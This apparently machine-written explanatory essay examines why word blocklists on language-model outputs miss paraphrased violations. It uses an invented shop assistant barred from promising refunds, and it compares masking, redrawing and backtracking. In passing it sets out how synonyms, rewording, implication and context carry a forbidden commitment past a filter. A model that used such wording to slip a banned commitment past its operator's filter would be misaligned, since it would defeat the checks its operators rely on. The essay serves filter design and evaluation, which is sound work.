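# The paraphrase problem for word-list filters on generative model outputs

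## What does a blocklist on model outputs do, and what can it not see?

A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or patterns that trigger a filter when they appear in a text. Companies that run generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots, often apply one to the models' outputs. A program checks each output against the list and withholds or alters the output if it finds a match. Forums and e-mail systems used word lists against profanity and spam before these models existed.

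A blocklist is usually meant to enforce a rule about meaning. For example, a company may forbid its chatbot to threaten people or commit the company to a payment. But the filter only checks for particular strings of characters. The same meaning can be worded in many ways, and a word can have many meanings, so the list never quite matches the rule. Below, a *violation* is an output whose meaning breaks the rule, whatever its wording.

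The running example is an invented online shop whose support assistant is built on a language model. The assistant may not promise refunds, because only staff can approve them and a customer could hold the shop to what the assistant wrote. The shop's developers enforce this rule with a blocklist of three entries: "refund", "guarantee" and "promise".

### How a model writes, and where the filter sits

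A language model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text that range from one character to one word, according to Google Cloud's *Agent settings*. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is e^(score of *i*) divided by the sum of e^(score) over all tokens. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

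*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, a tutorial on an early OpenAI model, lists the most likely tokens at one such step. " Paris" (the leading space belongs to the token) had a probability of 41%, "par" had 13%, and " France", " The" and " fr" had just under 2% each. The model normally picks somewhat at random, so the same question can produce differently worded answers, and the shop cannot know in advance which one a customer will get.

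In most products the filter runs outside this cycle. The model finishes all or part of a reply, and the text passes through the filter before it reaches the screen. Many products can also run a list over the user's prompt, but this needs some care. Google's enterprise assistant refuses to answer if a banned phrase appears in either the user's query or the model's response. Under that rule, the shop's customers could not ask about a refund. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers separate switches for prompts and responses in its model-hosting service, Bedrock, according to its *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*.

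### Matching, step by step

Most filters first normalise the text by removing differences that should not affect a match, such as capitals, punctuation and accents. *Denied words*, a help page from the chatbot vendor ingenious.ai, lists "CRYPTO", "crypto!" and "crYpto." as matches for the entry "crypto". Google has an option that makes "cafe" also match "café". The word filter in TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering* ignores capitalisation by default, while the pattern filter in NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration*, part of the NeMo Guardrails library, is case-sensitive by default. With NVIDIA's default, the entry "refund" would not match "Refund approved".

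The filter then compares the text with the list, in the simplest case by looking for each entry exactly as written. AWS offers exact matching for entries of up to three words, so the shop could add "money back" but not "you will get your money back".

An exact match can ignore word boundaries or respect them, and Google Cloud's *Configure the assistant* documents both options. With a simple string match, the entry "Hello" blocks both "Hello world" and "Helloworld"; with a word-boundary match, "Helloworld" passes. A simple string match on the shop's entry "promise" blocks every reply that contains "compromise". A word-boundary match lets "compromise" through but also misses "promised", "refunds" and "guaranteed", just as NVIDIA's pattern for the whole word "password" doesn't match "passwords".

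Developers usually handle inflected forms by listing stems, the part of a word that its forms share. The stem "refund" covers "refunds", "refunded" and "refundable", and "promis" covers "promised" and "promising". But "promis" also makes the shop's filter block a reply about a promising new range of kettles. Stems don't help with irregular verbs either, because "give back" and "gave back" share only their first letter, which is too short to be worth listing.

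A regular expression is a compact notation for a set of strings. In `\b(refund|guarantee|promis)\w*`, `\b` marks the edge of a word, the upright bars separate alternatives, and `\w*` allows any further letters, so one line matches words that begin with any of the three stems. Microsoft accepts both regular expressions and exact entries in the blocklists for its hosted models, at up to 1,000 characters per entry. Regular expressions work best when the forbidden text has a fixed format. NVIDIA's examples include US social security numbers (three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits) and credit card numbers.

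A refund promise has no such form, so patterns written to catch one both flag harmless sentences and miss real promises. The pattern `you('ll| will) get .{0,40}back` matches "you'll get your money back", but it also matches "you'll get an email back" and misses "the money is on its way to your card".

Approximate matching tolerates small differences in spelling, usually measured by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. If the shop's list contains "refund" and "promise", a tolerance of one edit catches the misspellings "refnd" and "promisse", but also the unrelated words "defund" and "premise". Language models seldom misspell words unprompted, so approximate matching mainly helps when users try to make a model disguise what it writes.

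Each of these steps catches more variants of the listed word, but only those with similar spelling, and a paraphrase may share none of its spelling. A filter that checks only the output must also treat identical outputs identically. If one customer asks "So I'll have the £60 back by Friday?" and another asks "Are you open on Sunday?", and the assistant answers both with "Yes, definitely," only the first answer is a violation, but the list must block both or neither. Better matching can't change that, because the promise depends on the question as well as the answer.

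### Text that arrives in pieces

Chat products usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, so the filter runs on incomplete text. By default, Bedrock applies its checks every 50 characters. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) illustrates the setting with a greeting cut at intervals of three characters, where the first two pieces are "Hel" and "lo, ". A filter that looked at each piece alone would miss "Hello", just as it would miss "refund" split into "ref" and "und".

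Overlapping the chunks helps a filter catch phrases that are split between them. In the default settings of NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, each check covers 200 new tokens plus the last 50 of the previous chunk. Any blocklist entry of up to 51 tokens therefore falls entirely within at least one check. That is more than enough for short phrases, but not for a pattern that links words several sentences apart. Smaller chunks reach the user sooner, but NVIDIA warns in a developer article that with 128-token chunks, a system may miss violations that span two chunks.

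A neater solution exists for fixed strings. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, lets developers specify strings that end the generation. It holds back one character fewer than the length of the longest string, so that no part of a string is released before the whole string can be detected. Whole-word matching requires holding back one more character, because the filter can't distinguish "refund" from "refunds" until the next character arrives.

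Overlap does not determine whether the system checks text before or after displaying it. NVIDIA's default is to send the tokens first and check them afterwards. If the check fails, the stream stops with an error, but the user has already received the text. Bedrock's default is to buffer and scan each chunk before sending it, which adds some delay. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* also describes a faster mode, in which unsuitable text may appear until the scan catches up. The faster mode may be tolerable for profanity, but it is worse for promises, because a customer who has read "I promise you a full refund" has arguably received the commitment, even if the server blocks the text a second later.

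### What happens on a match

The most common response to a match is to suppress the reply. Bedrock shows a message the developer wrote in advance. NVIDIA's library returns "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." In Google Cloud's *Generative fallback*, a feature for customer-service agents, the agent's standard response replaces the generated one.

Some products suppress less than the whole reply. Microsoft's service cuts a completion off at the match, so "Good news, you will receive a full refund" would stop at "refund", and the customer would still see most of the promise. TrueFoundry's filter can replace the listed word with a placeholder, but "You'll get a full [FILTERED] by Friday" is still effectively a promise. AWS also has a setting that reports a match without taking action, so a shop could test a list on real conversations before blocking anything.

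A system can instead redraw, which means discarding the reply and sampling a new one from the model. Since sampling is random, the new reply may well contain no listed word, and the customer notices only a delay. vLLM can return several outputs for one prompt, so a developer could also draw a batch and send the first that passes. For some questions, nearly every reply contains a listed word, so the system needs to limit the number of attempts and suppress the reply if none passes. A new reply may also make the same promise in words that are not on the list.

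Token masking acts earlier, while the model is generating text. At each step, the software sets the probability of chosen tokens to zero before it picks the next one, so the model continues with other probable tokens. OpenAI offers a similar control called logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that a developer attaches to a token. OpenAI says a value of −100 will block the token "in most cases". If the software adds the bias directly to the token's score, then by the formula above, a bias of −100 multiplies the token's weight by e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44).

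The setting takes tokens, not text, which complicates masking. "refund", " refund" and "Refund" can be three different tokens, and a developer has to find each of them. A long or rare word may have no token of its own. If a model's vocabulary splits "refund" into "ref" and "und", banning "ref" would also block "reference". vLLM therefore bars only the last token of a listed sequence, and only when that token would complete the sequence. In this example, it blocks "und" only when it comes directly after "ref".

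### Caught, missed and wrongly blocked

Suppose the shop settles on suppression, with stems and without regard to capitals. Three replies show what the list then does.

"I promise you'll get a full refund by Friday" contains two listed words and breaks the rule. The filter blocks it, as it should.

"You'll have the full £60 back on your card by Friday" makes the same commitment, with an amount added. It contains no listed word, so it goes out to the customer.

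The shop would like its assistant to write "I can't promise a refund, but a colleague will look at your order today." The filter blocks this reply because it contains the same two listed words as the reply it rightly blocked, and the customer gets a stock apology instead. A harmless output that the filter blocks is a *false alarm*. This false alarm is systematic, because an assistant can hardly decline to promise refunds without mentioning refunds or promises.

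The shop has to count replies to measure how well the list works. The table gives invented figures for 10,000 replies that a careful human reader has also judged by meaning.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless replies | 30 | 9,870 | 9,900 |
| Total | 90 | 9,910 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of all violations that the filter catches, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The *missed share* is one minus recall, here 40%. *Precision* is the share of blocked replies that are violations, here 60 out of 90, or about 67%. Raising one of recall and precision tends to lower the other. If the shop adds "back" to its list and blocks another 20 violations along with 300 harmless replies ("I'll get back to you"), recall rises to 80% and precision falls to 80 out of 410, about 20%.

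Precision is also easier for the shop to measure than recall. The filter logs what it blocks, so someone can read those 90 replies and work out the precision within an hour. Recall depends on the 40 violations among the 9,910 replies that passed, about one in 250, and no log identifies them. A shop that reviews only blocked replies will see that the list blocks often and usually correctly, but it won't learn what share of violations the list misses.

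### Word lists in use

Word filters are a standard part of commercial AI services. AWS lists them in its main documentation alongside filters for topics and sensitive information, and suggests them for profanity and competitors' names. These are sensible targets. A competitor, for example, has one name and perhaps an abbreviation, so matching those words is nearly the same as detecting what the rule forbids. The *Denied words* page recommends a topic or harm-category filter for anyone who wants to filter a broader range of content without defining specific words. AWS and ingenious.ai cap a customer's own list at 10,000 entries, and Microsoft allows 10,000 terms in each list.

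In China, the same number is a minimum. Providers of public generative AI services have to assess the safety of their systems when they file with the authorities, and a technical document from National Technical Committee 260, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (February 2024), set out how. Its section on the "keyword library" sets a total size that "should not be less than 10,000". The library has to cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, terrorism and obscenity, and nine are forms of discrimination. The document recommends at least 200 keywords for each of the eight and 100 for each of the nine. These minimums total 2,500, and the provider chooses the rest. The document also recommends weekly updates.

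News reports of a 10,000-word minimum have the number right but slightly overstate how binding it is. The document reserves "should" for recommendations, and a provider that falls short of a recommendation can still receive a full pass. Providers were to use keywords, along with other means, to clean training data, detect forbidden input from users and spot-check the model's outputs, so the library was not chiefly a live filter on replies.

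The final national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the keyword library's total size, number of keywords per risk and weekly update schedule, but moves them to an appendix marked "for reference". The main text still lists keywords as one way to detect forbidden user input. It also explicitly requires an output filter for models that run on a user's own device. The device must review generated content with "technologies such as keyword libraries", keep logs, and update the library regularly when it is online.

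To pass the standard's output test, at least 90% of sampled content must be free of all 31 risks in its catalogue (the 17 above and 14 others, such as infringement of privacy). Human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 test questions. A technical check covers at least 1,000 questions, drawn more or less independently, and uses means "such as keywords and classification models". Classification models are trained programs that sort text into categories. The 2024 document called for separate keyword and classifier checks, each with a 90% threshold.

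A keyword check of this kind overstates a model's pass rate by the share of answers that are forbidden but contain no keyword. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer to 15% of the test questions, and the keyword library has a recall of 60% and no false alarms. The keywords flag 9% of the answers, so the model passes with 91%, but human reviewers find all 15%, and it fails with 85%. The standard sensibly keeps the manual check, which catches the answers the keywords miss.

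Both checks apply to the model's original output, before any other processing, so the 90% figure describes the model without its filter. A provider could meet it without knowing what share of forbidden answers its keyword library misses. If reviewers and the keyword library checked the same thousand answers, the share of violations that only the reviewers found would estimate the library's miss rate on those questions. The standard's test procedure does not include this comparison.

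## Why can the same commitment be worded in so many ways?

"You'll have the full £60 back on your card by Friday" got past the shop's word list because a promise in English doesn't require any particular words. Here, a *commitment* is an utterance that binds the speaker, or the organisation it speaks for, to a future act or a stated position. A *wording* is a string of words that carries a given meaning in a given context. Philosophers of language explained decades ago why one commitment can have many wordings.

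### Promising without the word "promise"

The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that people use sentences to perform actions as well as to describe things. They apologise, bet, resign and promise, and philosophers call these *speech acts*. One of Austin's five classes of speech act, the *commissives*, covers those that commit the speaker to a course of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a speaker can perform a speech act by naming it, as in "I promise to meet you tomorrow", or without naming it, as in "I'll be there".

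Austin's student John Searle objected that Austin had studied English verbs instead of the acts people perform by speaking. Some acts have no verb, and two verbs with different meanings may name the same act. The shop's developers made a similar mistake when they listed "promise" and "guarantee". Those words name the act, but people usually promise things without naming what they are doing.

Philosophers also separate the *content* of an utterance, roughly what it literally says, from its *force*, which is whether the speaker means it as a promise, a prediction, a threat or something else. The encyclopedia's example, "You'll be more punctual in the future", could be a prediction, a command or a threat. "You'll get your money back" is a prediction when a friend says it and a commitment when the shop does. Even an explicit verb like "promise" doesn't determine the force, since someone who mutters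 "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep hasn't promised anything.

Cohen disagreed in 1964, arguing that force is a superfluous notion. He held that the meaning of "I promise to read that novel" already makes it a promise, and that when a speaker uses "I will read that novel" to promise, the promise is implicit in its meaning. The sleep-talker example is a fair reply to his claim about the first sentence. But even if Cohen were right, it wouldn't help a filter, because an implicit promise is not a word that can be put on a list.

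Speakers can also perform one act by means of another. "Can you pass the salt?" is a question about ability that almost everyone hears as a request. Searle called such cases *indirect speech acts*, and his explanation relied on Paul Grice's account of *conversational implicature*, how speakers mean more than their words say. The hearer looks for the best explanation of why the speaker would say this in this context. If the assistant writes "Our payments team has your return, so keep an eye on your bank account," the customer reasons that watching the account would be pointless unless money was on its way, and concludes that the shop is paying.

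How far this goes is a matter of dispute. Bertolet, a sceptic about indirect speech acts, argued that the speaker in such cases only gives evidence of a hope or a desire and performs no second act. That seems too strong for the salt, but it fits some replies well. "I'd expect this to be sorted out by Friday" might be a commitment or might be optimism, and two careful readers at the shop could label it differently. (Whether a language model intends anything at all is a further question, which the shop can leave aside. Its rule concerns what a customer could reasonably take a reply to mean.)

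### Five ways past the list

A promise can escape the shop's list in five ways, and each is harder to block than the one before.

The mildest is a spelling variant, such as "re-fund" or "refnd", which normalisation or approximate matching can often catch.

A promise of a refund can also be worded with synonyms, such as "reimburse", "repay" or "money back". The developers can add synonyms to the list as they think of them, but this causes some false alarms, since "credit" also occurs in "credit card". A customer who writes in Spanish may get "Te devolveremos el dinero", which makes the same commitment but shares no word with an English list.

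A promise can be reworded so that no single word identifies it. "The £60 will be on your card by Friday" consists entirely of words that the assistant needs for other purposes. A promise can also be worded in 144 ways just by combining three subjects ("we", "our team", "the shop"), four verbs ("send", "return", "transfer", "pay"), four objects ("the £60", "your money", "the full amount", "what you paid") and three destinations ("to your card", "to your account", "to your bank"), without changing the word order or adding a date. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) mentions a group of computational linguists who listed 7,000 distinct ways to ask a database about programmers who work for department managers, using common words and syntax.

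A sentence can imply a promise without stating it, as when "keep an eye on your bank account" implies that a payment is coming. A pattern could match that sentence, but it would also match a warning about fraud.

The last way is to rely on context. If a customer asks "So I will get my money back?" and the assistant answers "Yes", the assistant has made a promise, but only the customer's message states what was promised. The filter could read both messages together, but its list would then have to cover the customer's wording, which can vary as much as the model's.

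### How rarely two people pick the same word

How freely people choose their words mattered in practice in the early 1980s, because computer users had to type the right commands. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) collected the words that people spontaneously chose for things in five domains. In every domain, two people favoured the same word with a probability below 0.20. A system that accepted only its designer's favourite word would therefore fail 80 to 90% of the time in many common situations.

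The same team had published the detailed figures in *Statistical Semantics* (1983). Two of the five data sets came from text editing, and the other three covered common objects, categories of swap-and-sale notices, and recipes. The researchers imagined a system that stores one or more names for each thing, and calculated how often a user's first word would be among them. That frequency is the recall of a blocklist made up of the stored names.

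| Data set | Two people choose the same word | Best single word covers | Best three words cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing, first set | 7% | 15–16% | 37–38% |
| Text editing, second set | 11% | 19–22% | 42–49% |
| Common objects | 12% | 26–28% | 42–48% |
| Swap-and-sale categories | 14% | 26–34% | 45–59% |
| Recipes | 18% | 31–36% | 58–67% |

The lower figure in each range comes from picking the best words on one half of the data and testing them on the other half. The upper figure comes from picking and testing the words on the same data, which slightly overstates how well they work.

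Simple algebra links the first column to the second. If a share *p* of people use a given word, two people both choose it with probability *p*², and the chance that they match on any word is the sum of these squares. The largest square can't exceed the sum, so the best single word can't cover more than the square root of the matching probability. For recipes, the matching probability is 0.18, so no single word can cover more than √0.18, or about 42%, of people.

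Expertise did not help either. In the recipe study, words that expert cooks supplied for other experts matched one another 11% of the time, compared with 32% for words that novices supplied for other novices. Data did help, as the most popular word did about twice as well as one that someone thought up without data. This is a reason for the shop to build its list from replies the assistant has actually written, and to expect little from asking a lawyer for synonyms.

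Longer lists gain recall but lose precision, as the shop's did when it added "back". Brennan, summarising the 1987 results, reports that even 20 synonyms for a command raised the chance of a match to only about 80%. In an application with just 25 commands, two people who chose the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time.

These figures are for naming a thing in a word or two. A commitment usually takes a sentence, which leaves more room for variation. People who talk to each other do soon settle on shared terms, though. In experiments by Brennan and Clark, people in separate conversations chose the same terms for a common object only 10% of the time, but partners within a conversation kept to their agreed terms in about half of cases, even after a shorter name would have done. The shop's list has to cover every conversation, so the variation between conversations is the relevant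 measure.

### What a longer list buys: an illustration

Suppose that the assistant has 10,000 wordings for a refund promise, and that their frequencies follow Zipf's law with exponent 1, a pattern that single words in ordinary text roughly obey. The second most common wording then turns up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Both suppositions are invented for the sake of the arithmetic. The share of uses that the top *k* wordings cover is

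(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000).

The second sum is about 9.79. Listing the top 10 wordings covers about 30% of uses, the top 100 about 53%, and the top 1,000 about 76%. Each tenfold increase in the list's length adds about 23 percentage points, so the first ten entries cover an average of 3 points each and the last 900 of the thousand an average of less than 0.03. Each wording outside the top 1,000 appears less than once in 9,700 promises, so a tester will probably never see it, although statisticians can estimate the combined share of such unseen wordings.

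Real list entries catch more than this, because an entry such as "refund" matches every wording that contains it. The result also depends heavily on the exponent, which is higher for a more repetitive speaker. With an exponent of 2, the top ten wordings would cover 94% of uses, and a short list would be nearly enough.

Language models can be very repetitive. *The One-Word Census* (2026) covers 105 models that had to give a one-word answer in each of 96 categories. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total. "Sahara" reached 99% in its category and "hammer" 95%. The most common answer took 58% in the median category, well above anything in the second column of the table, though naming an example of a category is a different task from naming a given thing. Answers varied more in some categories, such as virtues, where "honesty" led with only 23%. The census is decent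 evidence that a word list can catch a larger share of models' wording than of people's, at least where one word carries the meaning. It tells us little about sentences, because a model makes many such choices in writing one.

### One meaning, many strings of tokens

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of tokens, and the probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) showed how this distorts multiple-choice tests, which often count the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. If the right option is "computer", some of its probability may go to "PC", which isn't among the options, and a wrong option may then score higher. The paper calls this *surface form competition*, where a surface form is a particular string.

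*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the size of the effect. It subtracts the probability of each option as written from the total probability of all the option's synonyms, itself included, and adds up the differences. The same subtraction works for a blocklist. Suppose the assistant promises a refund after a particular question with a total probability of 0.30, and wordings with a listed word account for 0.18 of that. The filter misses the remaining 0.12, so its missed share for that question is 0.12/0.30, or 40%.

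The 2023 paper also qualifies the original finding. Competition among wordings can't change which option ranks first as long as the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Forcing more probability onto the options also does not always make a model more accurate. A model answering multiple-choice questions can therefore lose some probability to synonyms and still pick the same answer. A filter has no such margin, because every output with an unlisted wording gets through.

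Nobody can list every wording of a promise and add up their probabilities, but one can sample replies and sort them by meaning. Kuhn and colleagues did this in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) to find out when a model is uncertain about its answer. Uncertainty over strings is a poor guide, because a model may spread its probability over many phrasings of the same answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) clearly distinguishes uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about phrasing. Kuhn and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and grouped answers that entail each other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. They then added up the probabilities within each group and computed the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, over the groups instead of the strings. This *semantic entropy* is zero when one meaning is certain and grows as the probability spreads across meanings.

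Suppose the shop samples ten replies to one complaint, all worded differently. Seven make the forbidden promise of a refund, and three say that a colleague will look at the order. If we use natural logarithms and replace the model's probabilities with simple counts, the entropy is 2.30 over the strings, the maximum for ten replies, and 0.61 over the two meanings. The assistant therefore looks more erratic when we compare its wording than when we compare its meaning.

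A program can get this grouping wrong. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), two versions of mutual-entailment grouping scored between 0.61 and 0.89 against a human rater's groups, on three measures where 1 is perfect. Mutual entailment is also too strict for the shop's purpose. "You'll have the £60 back by Friday" entails "You'll get a refund", but not the reverse, so the two belong in different groups although both break the rule. The shop would do better to test in one direction only, checking whether the reply, read together with the customer's question, entails that the shop will pay.

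### Refusals as a test case

Researchers have often compared phrase lists with human readers at detecting one speech act, a model's refusal to do what a user asks. Anyone who tests a model's safety has to count refusals, and an easy way to do so is to search the replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", which is the shop's method applied to refusals.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes an early comparison of human reading with phrase matching. The researchers put 250 safe and 200 unsafe questions to models of the time, read all the replies, and also ran a program that looked for a few stock opening phrases. On the unsafe questions, the readers found that a small model from Mistral refused wholly or partly 36% of the time. The program found 7.5%, so it caught at most about a fifth of the refusals. When the researchers added a safety instruction to the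 same model, the readers counted 96.5% and the program 67%. For OpenAI's GPT-4, the figures were closer, at 99.5% and 96%, because nearly all of its full refusals took the form "Sorry, but I can't assist with that."

More recent results vary just as much, and the list again does well where refusals are formulaic. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of replies to the XSTest questions, against 96.3% for a trained classifier. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) supports string matching by citing a 2025 study in which Cao and colleagues found that it came close to the judgements of three annotators, but the method depends on refusals that follow a template. It did worse on a broader sample in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), which tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 replies from 32 models. The list's precision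 was 93.0%, but its recall was only 56.4%. It missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly ones in which the model declined indirectly. A *judge model*, a language model that labels replies by their meaning, found 92.6% of the refusals with a precision of 87.0%, so the list would have seemed better to someone who read only its matches.

The lowest recall figures come from Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, who labelled 4.2 million examples of training data. Against 450 examples labelled by people, two published phrase lists had a recall of 4.1% and 5.4%. Most of the gap arose because Glass and Miron counted every reply that failed to deliver what the user asked for, including remarks that a passage doesn't contain the answer, while the lists were made to find refusals of harmful requests. The figures are therefore a harsh judgement of the lists, but they are an apt warning for the shop because "don't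 commit us to a payment" is also a broader rule than "don't say refund". A judge model found 94.1% of the same cases, but two classifiers trained specifically on refusals found under 2%, so a trained model doesn't always do better.

The lists also raise false alarms. When Röttger and colleagues asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began its answer with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and the program counted this as a refusal. *sudoLLM* (2025) reports the same problem with sympathetic answers to medical questions. The models in that study were instructed to refuse in one fixed wording, but they produced many variations on it.

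Stock phrases also go out of date. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how 16 models declined harmful requests. About 90% of the refusals directly negated the requested action, and the rest used softer wording or left the user to infer the refusal. A list of phrases like "I can't" and "I won't" might therefore still work fairly well. But OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4%, so a filter that looks for "sorry" would now miss nearly all of the newer models' refusals.

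## What does a model write when a word is banned?

The shop could also use its blocklist to change what the assistant writes, not just to suppress finished replies. The developers can instruct the model not to use a word, mask the word's tokens, regenerate any reply that contains the word, or *backtrack*, which means returning to an earlier point in the reply and continuing differently. All four methods remove most uses of the word, but they differ in how many promises they remove.

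Translation researchers have banned words in order to produce paraphrases. Hu, Rudinger and colleagues (2019), in *ParaBank*, had a system translate Czech sentences into English without using some of the words in an existing English translation. With "occur" banned, "How often do earthquakes occur?" became "How often are earthquakes happening?" People then scored how close each result was in meaning to the existing translation. The average was 79.6 without a ban, 78.7 when the system had to avoid the existing translation's first three words at the start of the sentence, and 66.7 when it had to avoid three common words altogether. A light ban therefore leaves the meaning almost unchanged. A shop that bans "refund" is following much the same procedure, but it hopes to prevent paraphrases.

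### Where the probability goes

Suppose 4% of the assistant's replies contain the words "We will". The next word is then "refund" with probability 0.60, "reimburse" with 0.25, "credit" with 0.10 or "consider" with 0.05. The first three commit the shop to a payment, but "consider" does not, and neither do the other 96% of replies. Without a ban, 3.8% of replies (4% × 0.95) therefore commit the shop to a payment.

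If the developers mask "refund", its probability becomes zero, and the software divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.40, so that they add up to one. "Reimburse" rises from 0.25 to 0.625, "credit" to 0.25 and "consider" to 0.125. The share of replies that make a commitment is now 4% × 0.875 = 3.5%. Masking the most common word for a refund has therefore eliminated less than a tenth of the commitments.

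If the system redraws instead, it discards the 2.4% of replies that say "refund" and generates new ones from the beginning, each with a 96% chance of never reaching "We will". Of the replies that pass, about 1.4% (1.4 of 97.6 percentage points) make a commitment using "reimburse" or "credit".

| Share of all replies | No ban | Masking "refund" | Redrawing on "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will refund" | 2.40% | 0% | 0% |
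| "We will reimburse" | 1.00% | 2.50% | 1.02% |
| "We will credit" | 0.40% | 1.00% | 0.41% |
| "We will consider" | 0.20% | 0.50% | 0.20% |
| Other replies | 96.00% | 96.00% | 98.36% |
| All commitments | 3.80% | 3.50% | 1.43% |

Masking does badly here because it acts after the model has written "We will", when almost every likely continuation is a promise. It divides the probability of "refund" among the few other words that fit after "We will", while redrawing divides it among all the replies that pass the filter. Masking would work well if the list contained all three verbs, because "consider" would be the only word left.

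Redrawing doesn't change the relative odds of any two permitted replies. In the terms of *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), redrawn outputs, unlike masked ones, follow the model's own distribution conditioned on the constraint. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that to match this distribution, the software would have to weight each possible token by the probability that the model goes on to finish a permitted text, which masking doesn't do. "We will" would get a weight of 0.40, because 60% of its continuations are forbidden, but a mask leaves it at full weight.

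### The violation rate after redrawing

In general, let *p* be the share of replies that are violations before filtering, *r* the filter's recall, and *f* the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless replies that the filter blocks. A single draw is a violation that passes with probability *p*(1 − *r*), and a harmless reply that passes with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Let *a* be the sum, which is the probability that a draw passes.

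The system keeps drawing until a reply passes. The chance that it blocks the first *n* − 1 draws and then passes a violation is (1 − *a*)^(*n* − 1) × *p*(1 − *r*). Adding this up over every *n* gives *p*(1 − *r*)/*a*, so the violation rate after redrawing is

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

In the "We will" example, *p* is 0.038, *r* is 2.4/3.8 or about 0.63, and *f* is zero. The formula gives 0.014/(0.014 + 0.962), again about 1.4%. The average number of draws is 1/*a*, or 1.02, so redrawing adds almost no computation.

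The formula assumes unlimited attempts, and it applies to one prompt at a time because the system redraws from the same prompt. This matters for questions that nearly always produce a promise. Suppose a complaint leads to a promise in 90% of replies, and the filter has a recall of 60% and no false alarms. Redrawing lowers the rate of promises to 0.36/0.46, or 78%. That is more than double the rate under suppression, which would send a promise to 36% of the customers who made that complaint and an apology to most of the rest.

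False alarms make redrawing less effective. If *f* is larger than *r*, the filter removes a larger share of the harmless replies than of the violations, so redrawing raises the violation rate. That could easily happen at the shop, where the natural way to decline is "I can't promise a refund". Suppose half the replies to a direct request make a promise and half decline, and the list catches 60% of the promises but 80% of the polite refusals. After redrawing, two thirds of the replies make a promise, and the system needs an average of 3.3 draws per reply.

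Repeated draws also waste computation on outputs that the filter has already rejected. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues reduce this waste in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) by recording each forbidden continuation and subtracting its probability from later draws. The model then never repeats a recorded violation, and the permitted outputs keep their relative probabilities.

### Going back part of the way

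Masking can also lead a model to write something it would otherwise almost never write. *AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to complete a line of code that calculates the rank of a matrix. The model assigned 57.44% probability to `matrix_rank`, a function that the current version of the library no longer has. It assigned 19.21% to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which calculates something else. Under masking, the model could still write "matrix", because other valid names begin that way. The mask then blocked "rank", and the probability of `matrix_power` rose to 57.70%.

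They fix this by reconsidering earlier tokens when the mask blocks much of the probability. In the example, the software lowers the probability of "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps the token with probability 0.55/60.46, about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and picks another. Yongmin Li and colleagues proved that the outputs follow the model's own distribution under the constraint, which is also the aim of redrawing. Under the shop's ban, this method would keep "We will" with probability about 0.41 and otherwise open the reply differently, so about 1.4% of replies would make a commitment.

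Other backtracking methods return only to the start of the forbidden phrase. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes one built to remove phrases that language models overuse, such as "voice barely above a whisper". After each token, the sampler scans the text for listed words, phrases and regular expressions. If it finds a match, it returns to the match's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10*s*), and samples again. The setting *s* runs from 0, which permits the phrase, to 1, which in effect forbids it.

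Token masking can block harmless words that share a first token with a listed one. The sampler avoids this because it acts only after the whole phrase appears. Paech and colleagues compared the two methods on stories by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. At full strength, their sampler removed every listed pattern, and GPT-5 rated the stories slightly above the unfiltered ones, which scored 68 out of 100. With token masking and 8,000 patterns, the score fell to 28, and the stories became repetitive, misspelt and incoherent.

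The sampler is slow because every match sends the model back to an earlier position. A list of 1,000 patterns reduced output speed by 69%, and a list of 8,000 reduced it by 96%. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, and the shop's list is far shorter. They also trained models to avoid the phrases, which removes the delay.

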